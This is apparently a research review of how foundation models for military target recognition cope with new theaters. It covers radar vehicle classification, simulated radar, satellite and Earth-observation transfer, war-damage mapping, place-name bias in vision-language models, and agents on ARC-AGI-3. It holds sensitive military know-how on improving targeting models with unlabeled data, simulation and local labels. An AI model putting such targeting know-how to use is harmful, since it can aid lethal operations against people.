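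The model that averaged 79.6% had trained on some of the test images, though never on their labels. The 68,000 extra images came from ATRNet-STAR, the same collection as seven of the ten tasks, and some also appear in the tests of changed conditions. They raised the model's average by 23 points on those seven tasks, compared with 7 points on the three tasks from MSTAR and SAMPLE, which don't overlap with them.

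Inkawhich argues that the setting is legitimate because a user may have the unlabeled images before needing to classify them. An army that had watched a front by radar for a month would have such images. For an army that had just arrived, the 61.6% average is the better guide.

### Changes of angle and background

Nearest-neighbor classification is a deliberately simple test, so Inkawhich also adapted the models to each task with labeled images. The table gives the highest accuracy that each of three versions of DINOv2 reached on the 40 civilian types with any of five methods.

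| What changed between training and test | Photographs only | Plus other radar images | Plus unlabeled ATRNet-STAR images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Frequency band | 95.9% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Polarization | 89.1% | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| How steeply the radar looked down | 45.6% | 46.7% | 63.8% |
| Side from which it viewed the vehicle | 34.8% | 36.6% | 66.0% |
| Background | 24.3% | 27.1% | 47.6% |

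Changing the frequency band reduced accuracy only a little. But a model that was almost perfect under familiar conditions got at most 66% right on images taken from new sides and 47.6% on images with complex backgrounds. These accuracy results fit the skeptics' description of brittleness well, but Inkawhich didn't report the models' confidence.

The table also shows that once a model had plenty of labeled images for the task, pretraining on other radar collections added only one to three points. Pretraining on unlabeled images from ATRNet-STAR itself added as many as 29 points. It therefore helped most with new angles and backgrounds when it included images like those in the test, much as CLIP's success with drawings depended on training on drawings.

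The method of adaptation mattered too. With the version trained on ATRNet-STAR, LoRA adjusted 1.35 million parameters, including a small classifier, and scored 66.0% on new sides. Fine-tuning all 87 million parameters scored 43.7%, worse than the 59.7% that nearest-neighbor classification reached without training. In unchanged conditions, LoRA scored 99.4% and full fine-tuning 99.5%, so an army that tested only in those conditions would have had no reason to prefer LoRA.

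Newer models do better with angles but hardly any better with backgrounds. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang et al., November 2026) trained DINOv2 further on about 367,000 unlabeled radar images. The method compares two copies of the same image, with different brightness and artificial speckle, and penalizes the network if its representations of the same spot differ. Accuracy rose to 77.2% on new sides of the vehicles and 71.3% at steeper angles, but only to 48.3% on new backgrounds. After learning the vehicles from desert images, the model recognized 49% of them at factories, 49% in cities and 35% in woodland.

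Wu and colleagues say they kept test images out of pretraining. But their training data included the ATRNet-STAR images that Inkawhich found to overlap with the tests of changed conditions, so the same caveat may apply.

Their comparison also includes HDANet, a 2023 network for recognizing vehicles in radar images and the closest of these to a narrow model. It scored 33.6% on new backgrounds, better than Inkawhich's DINOv2 models that had not trained on ATRNet-STAR images. It did much worse than those models on the other four changes, scoring 16.4% on new sides and 63.1% on polarization. The scores come from different studies with different training methods, so small gaps mean little. Still, they suggest that pretraining made radar recognition more robust to most of these changes but not to a new background, the change most like a move to another theater.

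### How many labels radar takes

Inkawhich then limited the number of labeled images, using the 40 civilian types under unchanged conditions. He used LoRA for adaptation and averaged each figure over ten random selections of training images.

| Labeled images per type | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 14.8% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 61.5% | 82.7% | 91.8% |
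| Plus other radar images | 22.1% | 34.2% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 79.6% | 90.1% |
| Plus unlabeled ATRNet-STAR images | 51.7% | 65.4% | 74.3% | 82.7% | 91.6% | 96.1% |

The model trained on unlabeled ATRNet-STAR images needed 100 labels per type to reach 82.7%, while the model trained on photographs needed 250. Training on the unlabeled images therefore reduced the labels needed by 150 per type, or 6,000 in all. The caveat about test images doesn't apply here because Inkawhich kept this task's test set out of pretraining.

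Radar images from other collections helped only when labels were very scarce, and their advantage disappeared by 100 labels per type. Even the best model identified only about half the vehicles correctly with ten labels per type, whereas with camera images a few dozen labels were enough for a useful detector. Ten labels per type is a realistic number for an enemy's new equipment, so the data-scarcity objection is much stronger for radar than for photographs.

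High scores on MSTAR are weak evidence about radar recognition in war. SARATR-X-v2 recognized 98.7% of the MSTAR vehicles with five labels per type, but it had pretrained on other MSTAR images. The test is also easy, because there are only ten vehicle types and the training and test images differ by just 2 degrees in height angle. As far as Camus and colleagues know, all the vehicles stood on the same field.

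The design of the pretraining task made a large difference in the same experiments. In this kind of pretraining, a program hides parts of an image and the network learns to fill them in. If the network has to reproduce the exact pixels, much of its training goes toward reproducing speckle, which carries no information about the vehicle. In SARATR-X-v2, the network instead predicts structure at several scales, which changed about 100 times less than the pixels did when artificial speckle was added. With one labeled image per type, accuracy on MSTAR rose from 71.7% to 93.4%. Better methods can thus get more out of a small collection, though most published methods have been tested on the same few collections.

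### Training on simulated radar

An army with no radar images of a vehicle can simulate them, but models trained on photographs handle the differences between simulated and measured radar images poorly. Inkawhich tested the original DINOv2 on SAMPLE, a set of simulated and measured radar images of ten vehicle types. The model grouped the images by whether they were simulated or measured instead of by vehicle, and its nearest-neighbor accuracy was 20.6%, about twice what guessing would give. Training DINOv2 on radar images raised accuracy to 59.5%, and adding the ATRNet-STAR images raised it to 72.9%, although none of those images came from SAMPLE.

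Fine-tuning the first SARATR-X model on the simulated images gave the best result, 89%. That model's pretraining data included images from MSTAR and SAMPLE, so prior exposure to the measured images may explain part of its success.

SAMPLE is also a favorable test. Camus and colleagues point out that it shows the vehicles only from angles between 10 and 80 degrees, and that its designers used detailed information about the measured vehicles to make the simulations match. Earlier methods had reached almost 95% on SAMPLE but fell to 66% when conditions were slightly less favorable.

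Camus and colleagues, at the French company Scalian and the French defense ministry, used cruder information. They downloaded one 3D model of each of the ten MSTAR vehicles from the internet and simulated its radar image every half degree around the full circle, at three elevation angles. Their simulator, Salsa, which traces radar waves as they bounce off surfaces, produced all 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

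Simulation speed matters because a radar image depends on many conditions. For example, some waves bounce off the ground onto the vehicle before returning to the radar, so the ground alters the vehicle's pattern. A classifier trained on simulations without these bounces recognized 78% of the measured MSTAR images. Adding perfectly flat ground to the simulations raised accuracy to 79%, and adding rough ground raised it to between 82% and 86%, depending on the roughness. Nobody knows in advance what ground an enemy vehicle will be on, so the team simulated 30 kinds in under four hours and trained a classifier on a mix of nine. Its accuracy was 87%, with no measured images in the training set.

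The classifier was a standard network that learned the vehicles from simulated images alone, so fast simulation weakens the data-scarcity objection for narrow models as well as for foundation models. However, the team still tested it on MSTAR, and set the simulator to match that radar's resolution and noise. Like TNO's renderings, the simulations needed a 3D model of each vehicle. On simulated test images, models trained on one kind of ground lost almost 4 points on other kinds. The team has not yet varied turret positions or added nearby trees.

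### Borrowing from optical models

Photographs of a vehicle are usually easier to get than radar images of it, so several groups have tried to transfer what optical models have learned. Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, used aerial photographs and radar images of ten types of civilian vehicle in Dayton, Ohio. They ran the photographs through DINOv3 and averaged its lists of numbers for each type, which gave one reference list for buses, one for vans, and so on. They then adapted a second copy of DINOv3 to the radar images while minimizing

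(1 − λ) × (classification error) + λ × (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the list for a radar image and the reference list for its type. The second term is zero when the two lists point in the same direction, and λ, which the team set to 0.6, is the weight given to that term. The finished model needs only radar images.

A frozen DINOv3 with a small classifier identified 26.9% of the vehicles correctly. Adapting it to radar images alone raised this to 29.8%, and adding the references from photographs raised it to 33.3%. To test whether the photographs mattered, the team replaced the references with arbitrary, evenly spaced ones. Accuracy fell to 29.3%, so the model had evidently benefited from information about the vehicles' appearance.

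That gain is still small, even though the model had about 456,000 labeled radar images. Of these, 80% showed sedans and only 353 images showed semi-trailer trucks, and the model recognized no semi-trailer trucks in the test. Many of the images were also too speckled and coarse to tell similar cars apart. When the team counted sedans, SUVs, vans and pickups as one type, accuracy rose to 52.2%, compared with 41.1% for the frozen model. Knowledge from photographs seems to help more with size and general shape than with fine distinctions between vehicles.

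Vision-language models offer another way to bring in outside knowledge. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, rated 115 models relevant to radar, 40 of them vision-language models. Those built specifically for radar had no clear advantage on radar tasks over broader models that had also trained on other satellite and aerial images. The team attributes this mostly to scarce public data. Governments restrict the release of radar images, collecting them is expensive, and labeling them takes specialists, so the radar-specific models are smaller and train on less data.

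Chen and colleagues scored the evidence in each model's published paper rather than running the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested many of the ratings, and people made the final decisions. For vision-language models, only 30% of the task-performance score concerns how well they handle radar without further training. The rest covers factors such as the number of tasks and whether others could reproduce the results. The finding is therefore better evidence about the state of the field than about which kind of model an army should choose. However, among the 75 image-only models, those built for radar got the highest average ratings on radar tasks, which fits Inkawhich's results.

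The review also warns that radar models are often pretrained on the same few public collections that their test data come from. Inkawhich marked this overlap in the results, but readers of other papers may be unable to detect it.

### Who holds the recordings

Stefanick's data-scarcity objection was mainly about labels. In radar, unlabeled recordings from the right setting can replace many labels, and Inkawhich mainly concludes that "data is gold, even if it's unlabeled". An army still needs enough recordings from the right radar, of the right equipment, in the right kind of place.

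Unlabeled radar images are plentiful. *SAMBA* (2026), a paper on another radar foundation model, contrasts "explosive SAR data growth" with an extreme shortage of labels. Satellite companies sell radar images, and one, Umbra, gives many away. RingMoE, a model for several kinds of satellite image, was pretrained on 400 million images from nine satellites. But quantity alone may not help much. On one ship-detection test, a smaller version of RingMoE scored 94.2, while SARATR-X-v2 scored 94.0 after pretraining on about a thousandth as many images. However, scores that high leave little room for a difference.

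Public radar images of military vehicles are much scarcer. MSTAR is about 30 years old, and ATRNet-STAR shows civilian vehicles. Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold most other such images and keep them secret. Published results may therefore understate what a major military can do with its own archive, but outsiders cannot check.

States that have watched an area for a long time have an advantage. An air force that has flown radar patrols along a border for years could pretrain a model on those recordings without paying anyone to label them. A state that enters a war somewhere it has never watched would have to start with recordings from other places, and in Inkawhich's tests such recordings did little to help models recognize vehicles from new angles or against new backgrounds.

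## Transfer from one region or war to another

The radar tests changed one condition at a time, but an army that enters a new theater faces many changes at once. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes existing methods of adapting detectors for treating the difference between two places as a single problem. It helps to separate the causes of that difference because no single remedy works for all of them.

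| What changes | Example | Would unlabeled local images repair it? | Would a few local labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and climate | A detector that learned from desert video moves to snowy forest | Partly, at best | Partly, and usually more |
| Equipment | The enemy fields a launcher that is missing from the training images | No | Often |
| Sensors | A new satellite records different wavelengths | Partly | Partly |
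| Enemy behavior | Crews start parking howitzers under trees | No | Until the crews change their habits again |
| Meaning | Farm trucks that were harmless in the last war now carry rockets | No | Only if all the trucks are armed, or the armed ones look different |

Unlabeled images can teach a model how things look in a given place or through a given sensor, but not what a new launcher is called or what a truck is for. Labels can teach it both. Even one labeled example per class helped a great deal on the DIOR aerial images. Neither labeled nor unlabeled images help if only some of the trucks carry rockets and tarpaulins hide the loads, because the images don't show which trucks carry them.

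### The worst region of the world

FMoW-WILDS, one of the ten datasets in *WILDS*, tests how well models cope with later years and different regions. A model has to identify how a building or piece of land is used from satellite photographs taken in over 200 countries, choosing from 62 categories such as shopping mall or road bridge. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the final test images from 2016 to 2018. The benchmark measures average accuracy and accuracy in the worst of five regions, which is generally Africa. Africa has the second-smallest number of training images, but Oceania has even fewer, so a shortage of images can't fully explain Africa's lower accuracy.

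In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* reported that pretrained models did better on this test after fine-tuning on the satellite images, but only by about as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary test images predicted. CLIP had been unusually robust on altered sets of everyday photographs but showed no such advantage here.

Scores have risen since then. *AutoFT* (2024) used a large CLIP model and beat every earlier entry on the benchmark's leaderboard. It relied on at most 1,000 labeled images from outside the training years to choose how to fine-tune the model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) confirms that CLIP still does poorly on these images without fine-tuning and much better with it.

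A model's score in its worst region can rise without narrowing the gap between regions. Suppose its average accuracy rises from 55% to 70% while its accuracy in Africa rises from 35% to 50%. Both are 15 points higher, so the gap between them is still 20 points. The 2021 results suggest that pretraining has mostly raised accuracy in all regions together, and there is no good evidence that accuracy in Africa has caught up.

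FMoW-WILDS is also an easier test than a move to a new theater, because the training images already include all five regions. Even so, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) found that the leading models all lost significant accuracy on images from later years.

A few labels may also improve a model's accuracy without making it better at detecting unfamiliar things. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP-based models can detect images that belong to none of their known classes. On another WILDS dataset, of wildlife photographs, a few labeled examples made the models much more accurate, but models without those examples were better at detecting unfamiliar animals. An army that adapts a model with local labels should therefore test separately how it handles types of vehicle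 that nobody has labeled.

### Earth-observation models in places without labels

Earth-observation foundation models learn from large collections of satellite data, often including infrared and radar. Their record so far is disappointing, even though many of them have trained on unlabeled images from all over the world and should therefore be good at regional transfer. According to the review *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026), the benchmark *PANGAEA* (2024) showed that these models don't consistently beat networks trained with labels for a single task. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) found that no one model is best at everything.

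Neither result is strong evidence about unfamiliar regions. In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested these directly by fine-tuning eight pretrained models using only labels from outside Africa. The models had to predict plant biomass, three soil properties, and which mammals live in an area. On four of the five tasks, they did significantly worse in Africa than on new images from the regions used for fine-tuning.

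A network with no pretraining did about as well as the best pretrained models. It ranked first overall with all the training labels and fourth with 5% of them. In Africa it also ranked fourth, ahead of one of the pretrained models that took several kinds of data. The comparison was not quite even, because this network received all 12 available kinds of data, including rainfall, temperature and elevation, while each pretrained model could use only the kinds it had trained on. A similar network that received only color images ranked poorly, so the extra data probably explains much of the first network's performance.

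Gordon and colleagues then tried to adapt the models with unlabeled images from the new region. They gave each model the side task of reconstructing all 12 kinds of data from its own internal representation. In a new place, the model first adjusts itself to do the side task better, then makes its estimate. This improved results on all five tasks. But for biomass and two of the soil properties, the benefit in Africa shrank to almost nothing for the rarest values, where the models had the least data to go on.

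The comparison that matters most for the skeptics' argument is *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, May 2026), which tested eight Earth-observation models on 11 tasks in which the time, place, scale, sensor or data source changed. The models did about 20% worse after the change, regardless of their size, design, pretraining or fine-tuning method. General vision models and networks trained only with labels were about as robust as the Earth-observation models. So for civilian satellite images, pretraining has not made models noticeably more robust to changed conditions. A pretrained model may still be the better choice if it starts out more accurate or needs fewer labels.

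Changes of sensor also cause problems. Most labeled satellite images come from older satellites, and newer satellites often record different spectral bands. *GeoCrossBench* (Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on some bands and tested them on others, and every model lost significant accuracy.

Small differences in score between these models mean little. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), which audited 152 papers, warns that when researchers test models differently, the choice of benchmark can account for most of the apparent progress. The published papers don't show how much differences in testing affected the comparison for one model, CROMA. Lavista Ferres and Kerner (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, reran 100 models under identical conditions. General vision models were competitive with Earth-observation models at classifying ordinary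 color images, while Earth-observation models did better with data from many spectral bands. But when the researchers compared two of the ten best classifiers on a single dataset, the margins of error overlapped 73% of the time.

An army might at least be able to predict where its model will do badly. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) measures how far apart two regions' data are with optimal transport, which finds the least total change that would turn one dataset into the other. This distance predicted well how hard it was to transfer a model, and calculating it required no labels. But like the term D in Ben-David's theorem, it can miss concept shift.

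### Moving a vehicle detector

In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran a test at Carnegie Mellon University and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory that is closer to targeting than soil chemistry is. They trained detectors to find cars in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and then tested them on photographs of Utah with the same resolution. The table gives average precision in Utah.

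| Method | Score in Utah |
|---|---|
| Four detectors trained in New Zealand, with no adaptation | 53.1 to 63.2 |
| Five methods that adapt with unlabeled Utah images | 29.0 to 56.0 |
| Three pretrained detectors given only a description of the object | 8.7 to 17.9 |
| The four detectors, with yes-or-no labels and generated images | 68.8 to 75.4 |

All five methods that used unlabeled images did worse than the same type of detector with no adaptation, even though unlabeled images had helped a great deal with radar. One difference is that Inkawhich used the images to continue a model's pretraining, while most of these methods tried to make the two places look alike to a finished detector.

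The last row shows Fang and colleagues' own method. Someone marks whether each small square of the Utah photographs contains a vehicle, without saying where. An image generator learns from these squares to produce new pictures of Utah, and software draws boxes around the vehicles in them. This raised one detector's score from 62.9 to 75.4. The method used many of these simple labels. The Utah training set contains about 2.1 million squares, each 14 meters wide, of which about 15,600 contain a vehicle. The main comparison doesn't include a detector trained on fully labeled Utah images, so it doesn't show how much of the loss remained.

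The pretrained detectors in the third row had never trained on images from Utah or New Zealand and did very badly. Newer models would probably do better, but in 2025 detectors with general knowledge of cars still needed training on aerial views to do well.

European researchers got a similar result with military vehicles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on footage from a military site in France and a snowy test range in Norway. The footage showed Soviet-designed tanks, howitzers and troop carriers alongside civilian cars. Only the project's partners have it, so no public model can have trained on it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van, yet the best one's average precision only approached 30%.

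Further training on drone images of Chinese cities improved the detectors' results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results support this only in part, since they didn't train any detector on such images. The study also can't separate the effects of snow and camera position, because all the French video came from the air and all the Norwegian video from the ground.

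### Damage maps from one disaster or war to another

Humanitarian agencies have the same transfer problem when they map destroyed buildings, and their experiments are the best public evidence on how models transfer to a war. The agencies usually start with xBD, a collection of satellite images from 19 natural disasters with more than 800,000 labeled buildings. No comparable dataset exists for war. According to *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024), satellite companies often release detailed images for free after an earthquake but not during a conflict.

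Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, took four networks that had won a competition on xBD and applied them to Mariupol, the Ukrainian city that Russian forces largely destroyed in 2022. They scored the networks with F1, which penalizes both missed buildings and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. If 100 buildings are damaged and a network finds 80 of them with 40 false alarms, its F1 is 160 ÷ 220, or 73%. The table gives F1 before and after training on labels from Mariupol.

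| Network | Three levels of damage | Damaged or undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38% → 59% | 56% → 66% |
| DualPathNet | 39% → 55% | 56% → 59% |
| SEResNeXt | 47% → 46% | 60% → 69% |
| SENet | 43% → 42% | 57% → 54% |

Local labels helped most with moderate damage, where ResNet's score rose from 31% to 72%. Risso and colleagues attribute this to the difference between war damage and natural disaster damage. SENet, the largest network, gained nothing, probably because it memorized details of a small training set.

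The earlier training on disasters helped very little. A ResNet trained on Mariupol alone scored 56% on three levels of damage and 65% on two. The version that had also trained on xBD scored only three points and one point higher, respectively. These were narrow models, so the result is not direct evidence about foundation models, but it shows that a large collection of labeled images from other places can be a poor substitute for local ones.

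The team also needed many labels. Experts and the United Nations had labeled 6,310 buildings, and the team trained each network on three quarters of the area and tested it on the remaining quarter. *Toward the remote monitoring of armed conflicts* distinguishes scalable methods, which work elsewhere in the same conflict, from transferable ones, which work in a different conflict. The gains in Mariupol show at most that the networks are scalable within one city.

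*BRIGHT* (2025) tested how much a single labeled example from a new disaster improves damage mapping. It covers 14 disasters, including the war in Ukraine, and pairs a photograph from before each event with a radar image from after it. Seven networks trained on 13 of the disasters and then mapped damage in the remaining one. They were scored on the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. The best network averaged 39.4 with no local labels and 43.2 after training on one labeled pair of images from the new disaster, with a second pair used to choose the best version. Networks trained on plenty of labels from every disaster averaged about 48 to 52. The network that transferred best scored 51.4 with that fuller training, so the single pair recovered about a third of its loss.

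Adapting a network with unlabeled images again made little difference. Five methods changed its average score by between −2.4 and +0.7 points. The war in Ukraine was among the hardest cases for every network, and even those trained on labels from it scored only 41 to 47.

The radar data suggest a reason. Fire, flood and explosions change a building's echo in different ways, and the same kind of disaster can leave different echoes in different cities. A network therefore can't learn one echo for "destroyed" and apply it everywhere. A team without local labels also can't tell which version of its network works best in the new place.

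Some groups now train a new model for each scene instead of trying to transfer a finished one. With *HASTE* (2026), a system that responders used after the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, people label part of a scene and the system trains a model on those labels. A few hundred labels are enough to outline buildings well, though judging damage is harder. An independent check found that a model made this way after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey rarely marked undamaged health facilities as damaged but missed many damaged ones. An army using this approach would not need a model that transfers, but it would need analysts who can label quickly enough.

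Local labels may also need new categories. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) uses DINOv3 to map changes in the Gaza Strip, with labels for new camps and damaged greenhouses as well as damaged buildings. A model trained on xBD's scale of building damage has no category for a camp, even if it works well in the local light and terrain.

### When a place name changes the answer

Users can tell a vision-language model about a new theater in one sentence of its prompt, which takes much less work than collecting labels. The risk is that naming the place may also lead the model to answer based on the last thing that happened there. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on satellite images of 43 places before and after a disaster, asking whether any buildings were damaged. Some prompts also included a sentence that named a place but did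 not mention a disaster.

| Place named in the prompt | False alarms on intact buildings | Real damage detected | Share of damage reports that are right if 1 image in 20 shows damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% | 33% |
| The place shown, where the disaster happened | 12.6% | 72.7% | 23% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the other two in the same way as for rare targets. Naming the true place made the models more likely to report damage but no better at recognizing it. Adding the date of the disaster raised false alarms to 21.6%. Showing the models a second image for comparison tripled the effect of the place name, although the extra image should have made the task easier.

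The effect was stronger for events that the models knew more about, and the port of Beirut, where an explosion killed many people in 2020, was one of the worst cases. It also affected the models' decisions. When they had one rescue team to send to an intact or a damaged site, they chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often if it was labelled with the name of the disaster's location. Even without a place name, they reported more damage in scenes that they took to be in countries affected by conflict.

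This failure comes from the broad knowledge that is supposed to help foundation models transfer. A place name can't affect a narrow classifier that receives only pixels. The experiments concern buildings rather than weapons, but a model trained on many accounts of one battle could plausibly report tanks too readily when an analyst mentions the same town in a later war. Giving coordinates instead of a name may reduce the problem, since coordinates alone raised false alarms by less than two points. None of the safeguards the team tried removed the effect without making models miss real damage or leave many cases unanswered.

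### What civilian geography leaves out

Civilian tests are good evidence of how changes in terrain, climate and sensors affect a model, because snow and infrared bands affect military and civilian images in much the same way. The tests are also easy to repeat, and researchers can check every answer. If a model loses a fifth of its performance when moved from one peaceful region to another, an army has little reason to expect a smaller loss when moving it between theaters of war, unless the army has better data.

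But civilian tests leave out enemy behavior. Cars in Utah are on roads and in parking lots, where a detector can use the surroundings as a clue, and their owners don't move them under trees when they learn that a detector is in use. Damaged buildings can't be moved out of sight. Civilian tests also contain few cases in which a familiar object has taken on a new purpose.

Hiding also distorts the labels. In Utah, annotators could find nearly every car by looking carefully, but in a war they can label only the vehicles that somebody has found. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers in an area and analysts have found 80 of them. If a model detects 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, it appears to find 90% of the launchers but finds only 72%. Training on more local labels won't correct this, because the missing examples are the launchers that the enemy hid best.

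## Language models and agents on unfamiliar problems

A detector moved to a new theater can often recover some of its accuracy with a few local labels, but a commander's staff rarely has labels for its work. It estimates what the enemy will do, drafts plans and rewrites orders when the situation changes, and few past cases come with a right answer. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* cites a study that draws on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, the earliest of them before tanks existed. The records show how each battle went but not how a different plan would have done. This is too little data to train a narrow model to command. A foundation model is useful for this work only if it can handle a new problem using instructions, a few examples and what it finds out along the way.

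### Learning from the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose an enemy unit starts sending position reports in an unfamiliar format. An officer could give a model three reports that analysts have already interpreted and ask it to read a fourth. If the model finds the pattern, it has learned something that was not in its training data, without any change to its weights.

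Retraining, by contrast, changes the model's weights. If W stands for the weights and x for the fourth report, retraining replaces f(x; W) with f(x; W′), where W′ comes from many small adjustments that fit the weights to the new examples. In-context learning keeps W the same and adds the examples to the input, giving f(examples, x; W).

Fixed weights can produce new behavior through attention. For each piece of text it processes, the network scores the earlier pieces for relevance and combines information from them in proportion to e^score. If two of the solved reports score 3 and 1, they get shares of 0.88 and 0.12, and the answer draws mostly on the first. Different reports in the prompt would produce different scores and a different answer. This example is simplified, since a real model repeats the step many times.

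In-context learning takes seconds and needs no engineers, and an operator can undo it by deleting a sentence from the prompt. But the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, and a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. An agent, a model that acts in steps and observes the results, can work around these limits by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn unfamiliar games this way. Each agent tries a few moves, then writes files recording the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It can read the files later, after the original conversation has grown too long to keep.

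How well the method works depends on what the model can already represent. In the *DetPO* experiments, adding example images to the prompt made one small model worse at finding rare objects. Written rules and game boards suit language models better than such images do.

### Games without instructions

Frieder's agents played games from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which was designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

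Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two people finished. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean most people could solve them all. The main test for commercial models uses 55 games that the Foundation keeps private.

The score for a completed level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person took, and a is the number the model took. The credit for using fewer actions than a person is capped. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and the test stops it at five times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15.

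In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by matching people on the first level of about 4 of the 55 games and failing everything else. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score in July at 7.78%. Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from the Foundation's paper and from Zeng and colleagues with later ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

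| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. For OpenAI's models, the adapted setup also preserves the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses long conversations. Neither feature is specific to these games. With extra reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one, so better memory helped it far more than longer thinking did.

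OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. An army that tests a model without the software it will run in could therefore badly misjudge how well the model adapts.

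In the Foundation's early tests, a program that Duke University developed for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The improvement came from a strategy that people had built into the program, and it was brittle in the way critics of narrow models describe.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The Foundation had wrongly expected models to need more trial and error than people even after they learned to win. The 96% figure may be less secure than the main scores because the Foundation revised five metrics after the launch, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

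Few models can do this without help. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the static puzzles of the older ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. These two models are closer to what an army could run on its own computers, away from a commercial data center.

Careful engineering can make up much of the difference. Frieder compressed an open Chinese model with 176 billion weights to fit on one graphics card, ran it for nine hours with no internet connection, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize competition. But the system was built for these two benchmarks, and Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together. An army would need to do similar engineering for its own problems.

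### Whether the models only repeat patterns

A common explanation for brittleness is that large models recombine patterns from their training data and fail when a problem doesn't match any of them. The studies of out-of-distribution problems that Cummings cited in 2025 supported this view of the models available then. As late as spring 2026, the Foundation argued that a model's ability to reason, unlike a human's, depended on its knowledge of the subject. It thought machines were still far from the highly efficient adaptation that leads to major innovations.

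GPT-6 Astra's play is hard to reconcile with that account. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves remained. In a separate setup where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then modeled the patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Proposing an explanation and testing it is close to the abduction that Hunter and Bowen thought machine learning could not provide.

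Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the system builds symbolic models of the games. He thought the main question was how robust that ability is.

Part of the rise may come from developers training their models on thousands of artificial games in the same format. The Foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colors, which the prompt had not mentioned. Anyone has been able to study the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 since March 2026.

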